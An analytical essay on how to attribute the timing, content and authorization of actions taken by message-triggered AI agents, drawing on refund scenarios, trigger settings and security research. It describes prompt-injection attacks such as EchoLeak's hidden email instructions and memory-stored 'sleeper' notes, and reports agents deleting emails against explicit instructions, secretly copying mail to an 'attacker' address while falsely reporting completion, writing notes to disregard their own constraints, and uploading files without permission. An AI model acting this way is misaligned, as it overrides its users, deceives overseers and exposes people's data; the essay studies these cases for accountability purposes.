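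The takeovers closely resemble Hardy's compiler. In both, an outsider named a target and, because nobody had set up the right check, a program used authority that the outsider didn't have. In a blog post on June 1, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection (he wrote "prompt infection"). The outsiders posed as people entitled to something the tool existed to provide and asked for it, so they didn't need to persuade the agent to abandon its instructions.

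This is stronger evidence for the sender's side than the laboratory study, because it comes from a real service and the outsiders controlled both timing and content. But according to Meta, they could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Some account holders had therefore blocked the takeover in advance, without knowing that anyone would attempt it.

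### A customer who only meant to ask

The main objection to naming the sender as the initiator is that the sender may not have meant to cause the action. The hackers and the researchers knew they were dealing with software and wanted it to do what it did, but the shop's customer may have pictured an employee opening the ticket the next morning. The customer intended to make a request, which leaves the decision to whoever receives it. If the customer never meant to cause a payment at 02:14, it seems wrong to say that the customer initiated one.

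The sender's side can reply that initiation depends on control rather than intention, which bears on blame. A man who leans against a wall and presses an alarm button he hasn't noticed has still set off the alarm, though his ignorance is a reason not to fine him. Likewise, the customer's ticket determined the time, the order and the amount, whatever the customer thought would happen to it.

The reply is right that a person can control something without knowing how it works. The ticket would have had the same effect on the agent whether the customer was thinking of a clerk, a program or nothing in particular, so the customer's state of mind doesn't matter if the question is only what the timing and details of the payment depended on.

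But the reply covers too many cases. Heavy rain determines when a cellar pump starts and how long it runs, yet nobody would say the rain initiated the pumping. If intention is irrelevant, the customer is in the same position as the rain. Those who hold that the sender initiates the action need some difference between the two, and the obvious one is that the customer asked for the money, which involves an intention.

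In cases of innocent agency, too, intention can help settle whose act something was, before anyone considers how much blame that person deserves. In *R v Michael*, the mother's intention was part of the reason for treating her, and not the boy who gave the dose, as the killer.

Defenders of this view can make a weaker claim, that the customer need not have intended every feature of the refund. This works well for the content of the payment, since the customer wanted exactly $60 back on that order. It works less well for the timing, because the customer sent the ticket at 02:14 without choosing that as the time to be paid, and would presumably have been content with a payment at nine in the morning. A customer who knew that the agent paid within seconds, and waited until the staff had gone home before writing, would have chosen the time much more deliberately.

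Even the modest claim fails when the sender wants the opposite of what the agent does. Suppose a company's email agent deletes an advertisement as spam. The advertiser's message determined what the agent deleted and when, so on a pure control test the advertiser initiated the deletion of its own advertisement. But the advertiser wanted somebody to read it, and only the person who had told the agent to delete such messages wanted them gone.

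## The view that each part needs its own answer

The spam example is easier to describe without naming a single initiator. The advertiser controlled the timing and content of the deletion, and the company had authorized it in advance. It's hard to see what further fact would settle who "really" initiated it.

People who take this view answer the questions about timing, content and authorization separately. In the Instagram takeovers, for example, the hackers controlled the timing and content, but nobody had authorized Meta's tool to send reset links to strangers. This lack of authorization is probably the most important fact about the takeovers, and an incident form with a single box for the initiator has nowhere to record it.

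Giving each part its own answer also explains why the two earlier views can both sound right about the same refund. People who name the shop are thinking mainly of authorization, and people who name the customer are thinking of timing and content.

The obvious drawback is that a manager who asks who started a payment usually wants a single name. She can still get one if she says why she needs it. She needs to know who wrote the ticket if she suspects fraud, or who set the trigger if she wants to stop payments going out at night.

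Philosophy, neuroscience and computer security each have a precedent for dividing a question like this into parts, although none of these precedents concerns message-triggered agents.

### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a triggering cause, which explains why a process happens now, from a structuring cause, which explains why that sort of trigger leads to that sort of result. When a thermostat turns on a furnace at six in the morning, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who wired the thermostat to the furnace rather than to something else.

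The refund fits this pattern. The ticket explains why the agent paid at 02:14, and the shop's set-up explains why a ticket leads to a payment.

Dretske sometimes treated one of the two kinds of cause as more important than the other. In *Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behavior* (1993), he gave the example of a terrorist who planted a bomb in a general's car. The general triggered the explosion by turning the key, but the terrorist killed him. We can therefore separate the causes without dividing the credit or blame equally.

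Dretske's distinction does not account separately for content or authorization. A ticket sets off a payment and also supplies the order and the amount, but Dretske's trigger has no separate place for that content. Someone can also help to structure a process without authorizing its results, as whoever wrote the faulty code at Meta did with the takeovers.

### What, when and whether

In a 2008 model, the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard separate a single person's decisions about what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. Someone might decide to phone her landlord, settle on six o'clock, and then decide not to call after picking up the phone.

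Brass and Haggard relied on a small number of studies. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, checked the model against 15 brain-imaging studies, using a statistical clustering method. Along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, decisions about whether to act involved areas nearer the front, while decisions about what to do and when involved areas further back. Each component also involved regions well outside that surface, contrary to the original model. Zapparoli and colleagues concluded that the components are partially independent.

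A second analysis, which drew on a large database of imaging results, produced broadly the same pattern, but the researchers cautioned that it came from experiments in which people responded to cues rather than acting on their own intentions. This makes it weaker evidence for a model of intentional action. The experiments are closer to the situation of an agent responding to a ticket, but brain scans of individuals can't show that different people may hold the different parts.

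Brass and Haggard's "what" and "when" correspond to content and timing. Their "whether" is the last-moment decision, by whoever is about to act, to go ahead or not. It differs from advance authorization, because a person can have permission and not act, or act without permission. The division into timing, content and authorization leaves out this decision, which matters for the cases below.

### Rules for releasing information

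Many programs have to release some secret information on purpose. A password checker, for example, reveals whether a guess was correct. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of safe release. In *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles* (2009), Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted them by whether they restrict what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when.

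A rule that a payroll program may publish the average salary but no individual's salary is about what is released. A rule that a shop releases a software key only after the customer has paid is about when. Sabelfeld and Sands classified work on preventing an attacker from influencing what a program releases under "who".

Sorting the rules this way makes it easier to notice what each one leaves open. The payroll rule strictly limits the content, but not who can cause the release or how often. The shop's standing instruction limits the amount, the card and the age of the order, but not the hour or the number of refunds in a night.

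Three of the four headings correspond to parts of the three-part division, if "who" includes the source of permission. "Where" has no counterpart, although control labels, which mark points in a program, serve a related purpose. Sabelfeld and Sands were asking whether a release is acceptable, not who initiated it, so their scheme supports dividing the question more than it supports any particular answer.

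### Three questions and the records that answer them

For a message-triggered agent, timing, content and authorization each become a question about what would have been different if one thing had changed, and each question needs its own record.

| Part | Question | Record | The refund at 02:14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | If the event had come an hour later, or never, when would the agent have acted? | The event that started the run, with its time and source | An hour later, or never. The customer's ticket set the time. |
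| Content | If this person had written something else, which details would have changed? | The source of each detail | The customer supplied the order and the amount. The shop's rule supplied the card. |
| Authorization | Without this permission, would any other permission have covered the action? | The permission in force at that moment, and who granted it | No other permission covered it. The shop granted this one. |

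Unlike the questions of timing and content, which are about what would have happened, the authorization question is about what someone had allowed. Suppose the shop had deleted the sentence that permits refunds but left the payment tool connected. The agent might still have paid the customer at the same minute, but the payment would have been unauthorized.

Counterfactual questions also have a known weakness when either of two events would have been enough to cause the result. If the customer had sent the same request by email and through a web form, removing either one would not have stopped the refund, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered. A record of the event that actually started the run solves this problem, which is one reason to keep records instead of relying on counterfactuals.

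Some of these records already exist in experimental systems. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer between an agent and the resources it uses. The software checks whether the agent may carry out a particular operation on a particular resource, and separately whether information with particular labels may go to a particular recipient. It also records what the agent is about to do before any call to an outside service, and afterwards links the outcome to the model's request, the permission and any human approval. If the system crashes after a call has gone out, the software marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the call.

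In Zhang's design, a record can never serve as a permission. Proof that an agent paid a refund yesterday doesn't entitle it to pay one today. This keeps the question of authorization separate from those of timing and content, because even a detailed history of who sent what doesn't show whether anyone allowed the result.

Zhang reports that all 33 tasks in the main evaluation passed, with no unauthorized effects among 119 checked. These are the developer's own tests, and Zhang presents the results as describing one configuration, not as a general failure rate. An administrator with database access can alter the records, and Zhang does not claim that the design eliminates prompt injection.

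References to data sources only partly answer the content question. They can show that an agent had read a ticket before it filled in "$60", but the agent may also have read a standing instruction and ten earlier emails. Finding out which of these the amount depended on would take a replay test.

### Whether identity tokens name the sender

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's access to a service without knowing their password. The program presents a token, a piece of data that shows what access it has. Under a 2020 extension, RFC 8693, the token can name both a subject, on whose behalf the program acts, and an actor, the party that acts. If several services pass the work along, the actor field can list the chain.

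RFC 8693 defines no field for the person whose message started the work. For the 02:14 refund, the subject would be the shop or one of its employees, the actor would be the agent, and the customer would not appear. A token may record when a server issued it, which isn't when the ticket arrived. A 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards, extends OAuth to AI agents acting on behalf of users. Its tokens record the user who consented, the agent and the application between them, but not a stranger who emails the agent.

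The omission makes sense because the payment system uses the token to determine whose access to apply, and the customer has none. Entering the customer as the subject would wrongly suggest that the agent was using the customer's permissions. The format lets services add their own fields, so the shop could include the ticket number, but other companies' systems couldn't interpret it. For now, a log kept alongside the token is the more natural place to record the sender.

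### How the parts affect one another

The three answers are not fully independent. A customer might write, "Please wait until July 1, because my bank is replacing my card." If the agent can schedule payments, the text of the ticket then determines the payment date. The date therefore has a source that can be traced, as the amount does, and anyone relying on a log that shows only when the ticket arrived would get the timing wrong.

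Timing can also affect authorization. A ticket that arrives just before midnight on the last day of the shop's 30-day limit qualifies, but would not if it arrived a few minutes later, so the customer's choice of when to send it helps determine whether the shop's permission covers the payment. Permission can also fix part of the content, as does the shop's rule that refunds go to the original card.

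Investigators can still answer the questions separately, but they can't assign each document to a single question. They have to read the ticket for evidence about timing as well as content, and the standing instruction for evidence about all three questions.

### Actions that no sender explains

A more serious problem for the three-part division is that sometimes neither the message nor the instructions explain what an agent does.

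In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she added, "don’t action until I tell you to." The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she had to run to the computer it was using and shut down its processes.

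Yue said the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, and she believed this had removed her instruction. But when she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence that the agent had kept the instruction, because her question had just restated it. Her explanation is more plausible, but it too comes from her posts rather than a published technical investigation.

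Yue started this run herself, so her agent was not message-triggered, but an agent that wakes for each new email could fail in the same way. The people who emailed her did nothing to cause the deletions. Yue chose the inbox and when to start the run, and she explicitly kept approval of each case for herself. Those answers are correct, but they don't explain why the agent deleted anything.

Cornelißen (2026) describes a later, stranger case in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, which summarizes a report that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026. During training, OpenAI asked an internal research model to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After compaction, the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It found none and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an extra address. In its reasoning, it called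 the recipient "attacker".

The agent later retrieved the original request, which had nothing to do with email, and in its reasoning it dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It reported the email work as finished and never delivered the document. The scripts did not run and no email went out. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run.

Compaction explains this case less well than Yue's, because the summary was accurate and still described the fitness document. OpenAI suspected a set of training data meant to make models more resistant to prompt injection, and removed it. But similar behavior had appeared in models trained without that data, so it can't be the only cause. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, likewise describes the cause as unresolved.

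Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that another OpenAI model, which was unreleased, inserted instructions into its own working notes, including one to disregard its constraints. OpenAI identified 27 affected notes. In another case, a model solved a problem correctly, then uploaded its own file to the internet without permission so that it could cite a web source as requested. The person who asked for the citation had some influence on the upload but hardly chose it.

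The agent's notes are hard to classify in a record of where each detail came from. They work much like a prompt injection, because the agent had no authority to loosen its own constraints, but no outsider wrote them. A log with categories only for the deployer's text and the sender's text would mislabel them, so it also needs a category for text the agent wrote earlier.

It is not clear how common such behavior is. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Agenten* describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified nearly 700 incidents of agents acting on their own. The monthly number rose almost fivefold. OpenClaw became popular in the same period, which may explain part of the increase. The count can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people rarely post about agents that work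 correctly.

### A fourth question

These cases raise the question of what the agent itself contributed. An agent's choice here means whatever the model's processing determined when the message and instructions left the matter open or pointed the other way. This definition does not require software to have a will, which the UNCITRAL Model Law denies.

Part of this already falls under content, and the rest falls under what Brass and Haggard call "whether". The shop's agent could have answered the customer's ticket with a question or passed it to staff, and neither the customer nor the shop could have been certain beforehand that the agent would pay.

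Replaying the same message many times, with the same instructions and tools, gives an estimate of how often the agent would do the same thing again. If it pays in all of 100 runs, chance has little effect on whether it pays, given that message and set-up, but if it pays in only 60, the message and set-up don't fully explain why the customer got her money that night. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents asked to move a file responded differently, which suggests that intermediate results are possible, although the agents may have had different histories.

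However, an agent that acts the same way on every run may still have contributed to the action. A model that always deleted emails against instructions would be predictable, but nobody would have told it to delete them. Investigators therefore have to compare what the agent did with what people asked for, as well as with what it does on other runs.

### How people divide causality between humans and AI

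People do seem to see AI systems as causes in their own right. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online studies with British and American participants. Everyone read a story in which bank accounts are hacked, usually by an AI system acting for a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could give high ratings to several at once.

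In the first study, a user told the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking as the method. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and the user 42.

The second study varied how much the user had decided:

| What the user decided | User's causality rating | AI's causality rating |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | 82 | 62 |
| Only the goal | 51 | 80 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 |

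The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people but list 162 across the three groups. This discrepancy is too small to explain gaps of 20 to 30 points.

When the user had chosen both the goal and the method, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they still rated the user as more of a cause. Everyday judgments about causes therefore depend on more than what would have happened otherwise, so accurate answers to the counterfactual questions can still differ from what most people mean by "initiated".

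In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants rated the human higher even when the AI had specified the method, by 83 to 57. So the human received the higher rating whether giving complete instructions or carrying them out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

The last two studies added more parties. When the story included the AI's developer, who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. This finding is harder to check because the study's results section largely repeats that of the next study. The final study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had chosen only the goal, the user's causality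 rating was 25, down from 51 in the second study, although the user had done the same thing in both.

That drop points to a risk in dividing the question into parts. If a company described a refund as the work of a trigger, a model, a payment tool and a customer, readers might think the company less involved than if it had written "our system", even though the facts were the same. The comparison is between different groups of participants, but the difference is large.

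The studies don't test the three-part division. Every story concerned a crime, and none involved an absent deployer whose agent was triggered by a stranger's message. The developer in the fourth study had built the AI but had not set it up for a particular job. Participants also rated causes rather than initiators. But the results make it hard to insist that only people belong in the answer, since most participants seem to have found it natural to rate the AI too.

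### The reply that the deployer granted the discretion

Defenders of the deployer view can reply that the agent's choice isn't a separate part. The shop could have used a web form with a fixed rule, but it used a language model because customers describe their problems in many different ways and it wanted software that could interpret them. On this account, the agent uses discretion the shop gave it whenever it interprets a ticket, so answering the third question also answers the fourth.

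This is right for many runs. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp "arrived in two pieces" without mentioning a refund, and the agent refunds the $60. Nobody at the shop foresaw that sentence, but interpreting such sentences was the agent's job. Likewise, nobody foresaw the exact wording of the help-desk agent's acknowledgements, but writing them was its job.

The reply fails for Yue's inbox because she gave the agent discretion over what to suggest and expressly kept the decision to delete. Connecting the agent to an account from which it could delete emails did not widen that discretion, though a defender might say that it did in practice. Being able to delete emails did not authorize the agent to do so, just as being left alone with the till does not authorize a shop clerk to empty it.

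The fitness document is different because no one seems to have told the agent what it could or couldn't do with email, so the purpose of the task has to set the limit. In agency law's terms, a script that secretly copies email is neither necessary nor incidental to writing a document about exercise.

Even when the deployer authorized the agent to choose, the deployer did not make the choice. An editor who lets a columnist write about anything has authorized the column, but the columnist picked the subject. Likewise, the shop authorized its agent to decide whether a vague complaint deserves a refund, but a full account of a particular refund would still need to record that neither the shop nor the customer made that decision.

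The reply holds only as a point about risk. A man who lets his dog off the lead in a park may have to pay if it bites someone, although he never told it to bite. Similarly, a deployer who connects an unpredictable agent to a payment system may have to bear the loss when the agent does something nobody authorized.

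## Who decides when the agent acts

The agent paid the $60 at 02:14 because the customer sent the ticket then and the shop's trigger reacts immediately. With a different setting, the same ticket would have led to the same payment hours later.

### From sending to execution

Getting from the ticket to the payment takes up to six steps. The customer sends the ticket, a mail system or web form delivers it to the shop's software, and the trigger detects it. The run may wait in a queue, and a person or an automatic safeguard may hold it for review. The agent then issues the refund by calling the payment tool.

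The customer chooses when the first step happens, and the shop's settings use that time to determine when the last step happens. A customer who knows the settings can choose among the times they allow for the last step, but can't make it happen at any other time.

Other companies also affect when the agent acts. Zapier, a service that links applications, offers two kinds of trigger. With an instant trigger, the application notifies Zapier as soon as something new appears. With a polling trigger, Zapier checks the application at regular intervals. Zapier's *How Zap triggers work* explains that the application's interface determines which kind is available, so the deployer can't switch between them.

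Most triggers on Zapier are polling triggers, which check for new items at a set interval. On the free plan the interval is 15 minutes, so a new item may take up to that long to start a run, according to Zapier's *Zap is running slower than expected*. The interval is two minutes on the next plan up and one minute on the plans above that, and deployers who pay can change it. Zapier may also hold runs for review when many items arrive at once, so one customer's refund could be late because hundreds of others wrote at the same moment.

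### The refund under three triggers

Suppose delivery takes a few seconds and nothing holds the run.

| Trigger | Payment for a ticket sent at 02:14 | Payment if the customer had sent it an hour later | Sending times that give the same payment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 02:14 | 03:14 | Only 02:14 |
| Check every 15 minutes, on the quarter hour | 02:15 | 03:15 | 02:00 to 02:15 |
| Daily batch at 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 | The 24 hours before 09:00 |

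With an instant trigger, the customer can choose any of the 1,440 minutes in a day and predict the payment to within seconds.

An agent that checks for messages every 15 minutes has 96 possible payment times a day. A customer who knows the checks fall on the quarter hour can choose among those times. A customer who knows only the interval can expect a payment within 15 minutes, after an average wait of seven and a half, but can't choose the exact minute.

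With the daily batch, payments can happen at only one time each day. If the shop announces that time, the customer can predict the payment even better than with the 15-minute check, but has much less choice over when it happens. Tickets sent at 02:14 and 08:59 lead to payment at the same time, while one sent at 09:01 is not processed until the next day's batch. The customer still determines whether there is anything to pay and on which day the payment happens.

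Choosing an instant trigger is a decision about timing, as defenders of the deployer view can point out, but it is a decision to let customers pick the moment. Similarly, customers of an all-night grocery choose when to walk in, even though the grocer set the hours.

### Zendesk's email trigger

Zendesk makes software that companies use to manage support tickets. It automatically creates a trigger for each AI agent that handles email. By default, the trigger fires when someone creates or updates an email ticket with a public comment, and it passes the agent the ticket's title and latest comment. The agent ignores replies from the company's staff and doesn't answer tickets more than three days old. The default conditions don't restrict the time of day, so a customer who writes at 02:14 starts a run at about that time, and can start another by writing again.

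Zendesk administrators can add conditions to the trigger that test whether an event falls within business hours or on a holiday. If the shop added the business-hours condition, the agent would no longer pay refunds at night, but it wouldn't automatically pay them in the morning either. Zendesk says its triggers run when someone creates or updates a ticket, so the start of the working day wouldn't set one off. The 02:14 ticket would wait until an employee dealt with it or the customer wrote again. The condition therefore lets the shop stop the agent from acting at night, but customers still decide when it acts during the day.

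Zendesk's time-based rules, called automations, run every hour on all tickets that aren't closed. Their timing is harder for a sender to predict. Zendesk says only that the run starts sometime during the hour, and it limits automations to 1,000 tickets an hour, so a busy night could push some tickets into a later run. But outsiders can sometimes learn the timing. GitLab, a software company that uses Zendesk, says in its public handbook that its automations run within about five minutes of the start of each hour.

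### An email that waits for a question

In these examples, the sender's message starts the run. When an assistant reads a mailbox only at its owner's request, the owner decides when it acts, but the sender may still influence what it does.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security research team, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. The email had no effect when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and disclose confidential details to the outsider.

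The outsider controlled what Copilot did with the information, but the timing depended on when the employee used Copilot. If she didn't use it until Thursday, nothing leaked before then. Her employer had permitted Copilot to read her emails and files, but nobody had authorized it to send their contents to a stranger.

Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident of a leak at some point but couldn't choose the day. The usual description of the flaw makes the employee's part easy to miss. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, used the term "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim's statement that the attack did not rely on "any specific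 victim behavior".

The employee unknowingly determined when the leak happened, like the general in Dretske's example who set off a bomb by turning his car key. Timing alone would be an unreasonable basis for saying she initiated the leak.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Other flaws that could make Copilot disclose information have since become public. Microsoft describes two from 2026 in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*, and says it has fully mitigated both.

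### Messages that take effect days later

An agent with a memory can act on a message long after the run that first read it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, studied this in always-on agents such as OpenClaw, which keep notes and can schedule jobs. They distinguish when an outsider's text enters the agent's storage from when it has an effect. The outsider does nothing in between. The owner may retrieve the text by asking about it, the agent may come across it during other work, or a timer may trigger it.

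In their main example, an outsider's email recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address the outsider controls. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from that email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the outsider's address. Only the owner may create such jobs, and the software treats this one as hers because she asked for it.

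The outsider chose when to send the email, the owner chose when to create the job, and a timer starts the job every day after that. Maloyan and Namiot classify the case as owner-triggered. That is right for the creation of the job, but less accurate for a run that the timer starts months later.

Maloyan and Namiot tested the step where the owner makes her request. They gave a model the saved note, a security warning and the request 20 times, and 19 times it produced a valid job containing the outsider's address. In a two-stage version, the outsider succeeded in seven of ten trials. Maloyan and Namiot don't name the model, and they describe the work as a position paper and leave a proper measurement for later. The trials suggest that a warning doesn't reliably stop a model from acting on a stored note, but they don't measure how often an owner would make such a request.

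This also makes the record of the event that started the run insufficient on its own. The entry would correctly show the owner's request and its time, but anyone who read only that entry would miss the email.

Some messages start work that then repeats itself. For example, agents in *Agents of Chaos* turned short requests into lasting background processes. Zapier warns deployers about a simpler version, in which a workflow writes to the place its trigger monitors and so triggers itself endlessly. Whoever sends the message that starts such a loop chooses when the first run happens. The software determines how quickly later runs follow, and they continue until somebody stops them.

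A sender can also openly ask for a later date, like the customer who wants her refund to wait until July 1. She has more control over the timing than a customer whose ticket triggers the agent instantly, because she doesn't have to be at a keyboard when the refund is paid. If the shop sends scheduled payments in its 09:00 batch, she chooses the day but not the hour. If the agent has no scheduling tool, it might pay her immediately, on the card she is about to lose.

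### The IFTTT study

Researchers studied who could trigger other people's software well before language models ran any of it. IFTTT ("if this, then that") lets people link devices and online accounts with simple rules, formerly called recipes, such as one that turns on a light when a sensor detects motion. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analyzed all 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared publicly as of May 2016.

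They gave every trigger and action an integrity label that records who could cause the event. The labels run from "trusted", for events that only the user should be able to cause, to "untrusted", for events that anyone might cause. Between them are labels for groups, such as people in the same building or online friends, and for sources that outsiders can hardly manipulate, such as the weather. A recipe has an integrity violation if its trigger is open to less trusted people than its action should be. For example, one recipe changed the wallpaper on a user's phone whenever someone posted a picture to a particular Reddit forum, so anyone with a Reddit account could change it.

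The team also labeled who could learn of each event, and counted a secrecy violation when private information reached a wider audience. They found a secrecy violation, an integrity violation or both in 9,637 recipes (49.9%), and integrity violations in 6,417, about a third of the total. They counted 7,782 integrity violations in all, because some recipes had several possible labels and each bad combination counted separately.

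The most common kind linked hard-to-manipulate sources to trusted actions and was usually benign, such as when a newspaper's website triggers a change in someone's lights. The second most common linked untrusted triggers to trusted actions.

These counts overstate the danger, as Surbatovich and colleagues acknowledged. They labeled types of event without knowing how individual users had set up their accounts. When they examined 200 of the flagged recipes by hand, they judged a little over a third to be innocuous. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues studied 732 rules that 28 people had installed. They found that significantly fewer posed realistic risks than the earlier work had suggested, and the participants were mostly unconcerned even after hearing about the possible harms.

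The study is still useful here because many recipes separate timing from content more cleanly than an AI agent does. One recipe switched a smart plug on and off whenever anybody posted an Instagram photo from a given area. A stranger could post many photos quickly, which would make a lamp flicker, disturb the household and perhaps damage the switch. The user had chosen the action, and the stranger controlled only when and how often it happened.

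One recipe can also trigger another, so a stranger's event may start an action that the user never connected to it. In simulated collections of 30 recipes, weighted by popularity, the researchers found an average of 1.2 such chains.

In November 2016, IFTTT introduced rules with conditions, but only its registered partners could write them. Surbatovich and colleagues gave the example of a rain alert that doesn't go out at night. Like Zendesk's business-hours condition, this limits when whoever or whatever controls the trigger can cause the action.

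### When the moment matters

Whether a single $60 refund is paid at 02:14 or 09:00 hardly matters, but timing matters more when a delay would give someone the chance to step in. Suppose a lamp is faulty and 300 buyers request $60 refunds overnight, all of which qualify. An agent that acts on each message instantly will pay out $18,000 before anyone at the shop hears about the fault. If the agent instead processes refunds in a batch at 09:00, an employee who arrives at 08:30 will find 300 tickets about the same lamp and can offer replacements or call the supplier before any refunds are paid.

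A delay helps only if someone uses it to check what the agent is doing. Meta's staff presumably had time to check during the six weeks in which strangers were taking over Instagram accounts.

The shop's choice of trigger can also decide whether a customer meets a deadline. Suppose a discount expires at midnight, and at 23:58 a customer asks the agent to apply it to her order. An instant trigger gets her the discount. If the agent checks for messages every 15 minutes, it picks up hers at midnight, just too late, and with the daily batch it is nine hours late. The shop can remove the difference by telling the agent to judge deadlines by when a message arrived. It needs a similar rule for the 30-day limit on refunds if it pays them in batches.

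Control over timing can also be worth money when prices move. Suppose the shop refunded foreign orders at the current exchange rate. If the agent acted as soon as a message arrived, a customer could watch the rate for a few weeks and write when it was in her favor. If the agent handled messages in a daily batch at nine, she would have to accept the rate at that time.

### How a deployer could show that it kept control of timing

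The most direct evidence comes from a replay test that changes only the sending time. The shop sends the same trial ticket at 02:14, 05:00 and 08:30 and notes when the agent pays. Senders control the timing if each payment follows its ticket by a few seconds, whereas the shop does if all three payments arrive at 09:00. The shop should repeat the test on busy days, because a long queue can make a sender-controlled system look like a scheduled one.

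For a past payment, the shop needs separate times for the ticket's arrival, its detection, any hold and the execution. A single timestamp can't show whether the agent acted promptly or waited for a rule. The arrival time should come from the shop's own system, since the date on an email usually comes from the sender's.

The shop's ability to switch the agent off at any time is weak evidence that the shop decided when it acted. Nobody there was awake to use the switch at 02:13, and being able to stop an action is different from choosing when it happens. Settings that work while the staff are asleep are stronger evidence, such as a batch time, an hourly refund limit or a hold on unusual volumes. So is a list of runs that those settings have delayed or blocked. If a person must approve each payment, the approver's click sets the earliest time it can go out.

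Control over timing can also be partial. If the shop lets the agent pay only between nine and five, customers can still choose when to request a payment during those hours. An accurate entry for a refund at 11:20 would record that the customer chose the time within limits set by the shop.

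## Who decides what the action is about

The time of the 02:14 refund was a single fact, but its content had several parts: the tool the agent used, the order the refund was for, the amount and the card that received the money. The customer decided only some of these. Another sender might control much less of an action's content, or nearly all of it.

### Four degrees of content control

A sender may supply the subject of an action, one of its details, the choice among actions the deployer permits, or a new instruction. To illustrate each case, suppose the shop's agent refunds the full price of broken goods unless the customer asks for something else, and the shop also lets it send a replacement, issue a voucher or pass a ticket to staff.

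| What the sender supplies | The ticket | What the shop still settles |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | "The lamp in order 5512 arrived broken." | The action, the amount and the card |
| A detail | "Only the shade is cracked, so please refund $25 of the $60." | The action, the ceiling and the card |
| The choice among permitted actions | "I'd rather have a new lamp than the money." | The list of actions to choose from |
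| A new instruction | A ticket that directs the agent to email the week's orders to an outside address | Only what the tools and credentials allow |

Even naming the subject gives a sender some power. A customer could name somebody else's order, so the shop would want its agent to act only on orders placed by the account that sent the ticket.

Some details put much more at risk than others. If the shop let customers name a new card, that detail would decide who got the money. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent whose user asks it to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person, even if the invoice contains no instructions.

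An outsider can also choose between actions with the user's full permission. In an example from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to read a webpage, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. This instruction lets whoever wrote the page determine who gets the email. A vaguer message, such as the complaint about a lamp that "arrived in two pieces", only narrows the options and leaves the model to pick one.

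A new instruction is a prompt injection if the sender had no authority to give it. It doesn't have to involve an unusual tool. When a malicious ticket gets the agent to refund $600, the agent uses the same tool as it would for a legitimate refund. He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change the inputs to a tool the task already uses. They consider the second kind harder to stop because taking tools away doesn't help.

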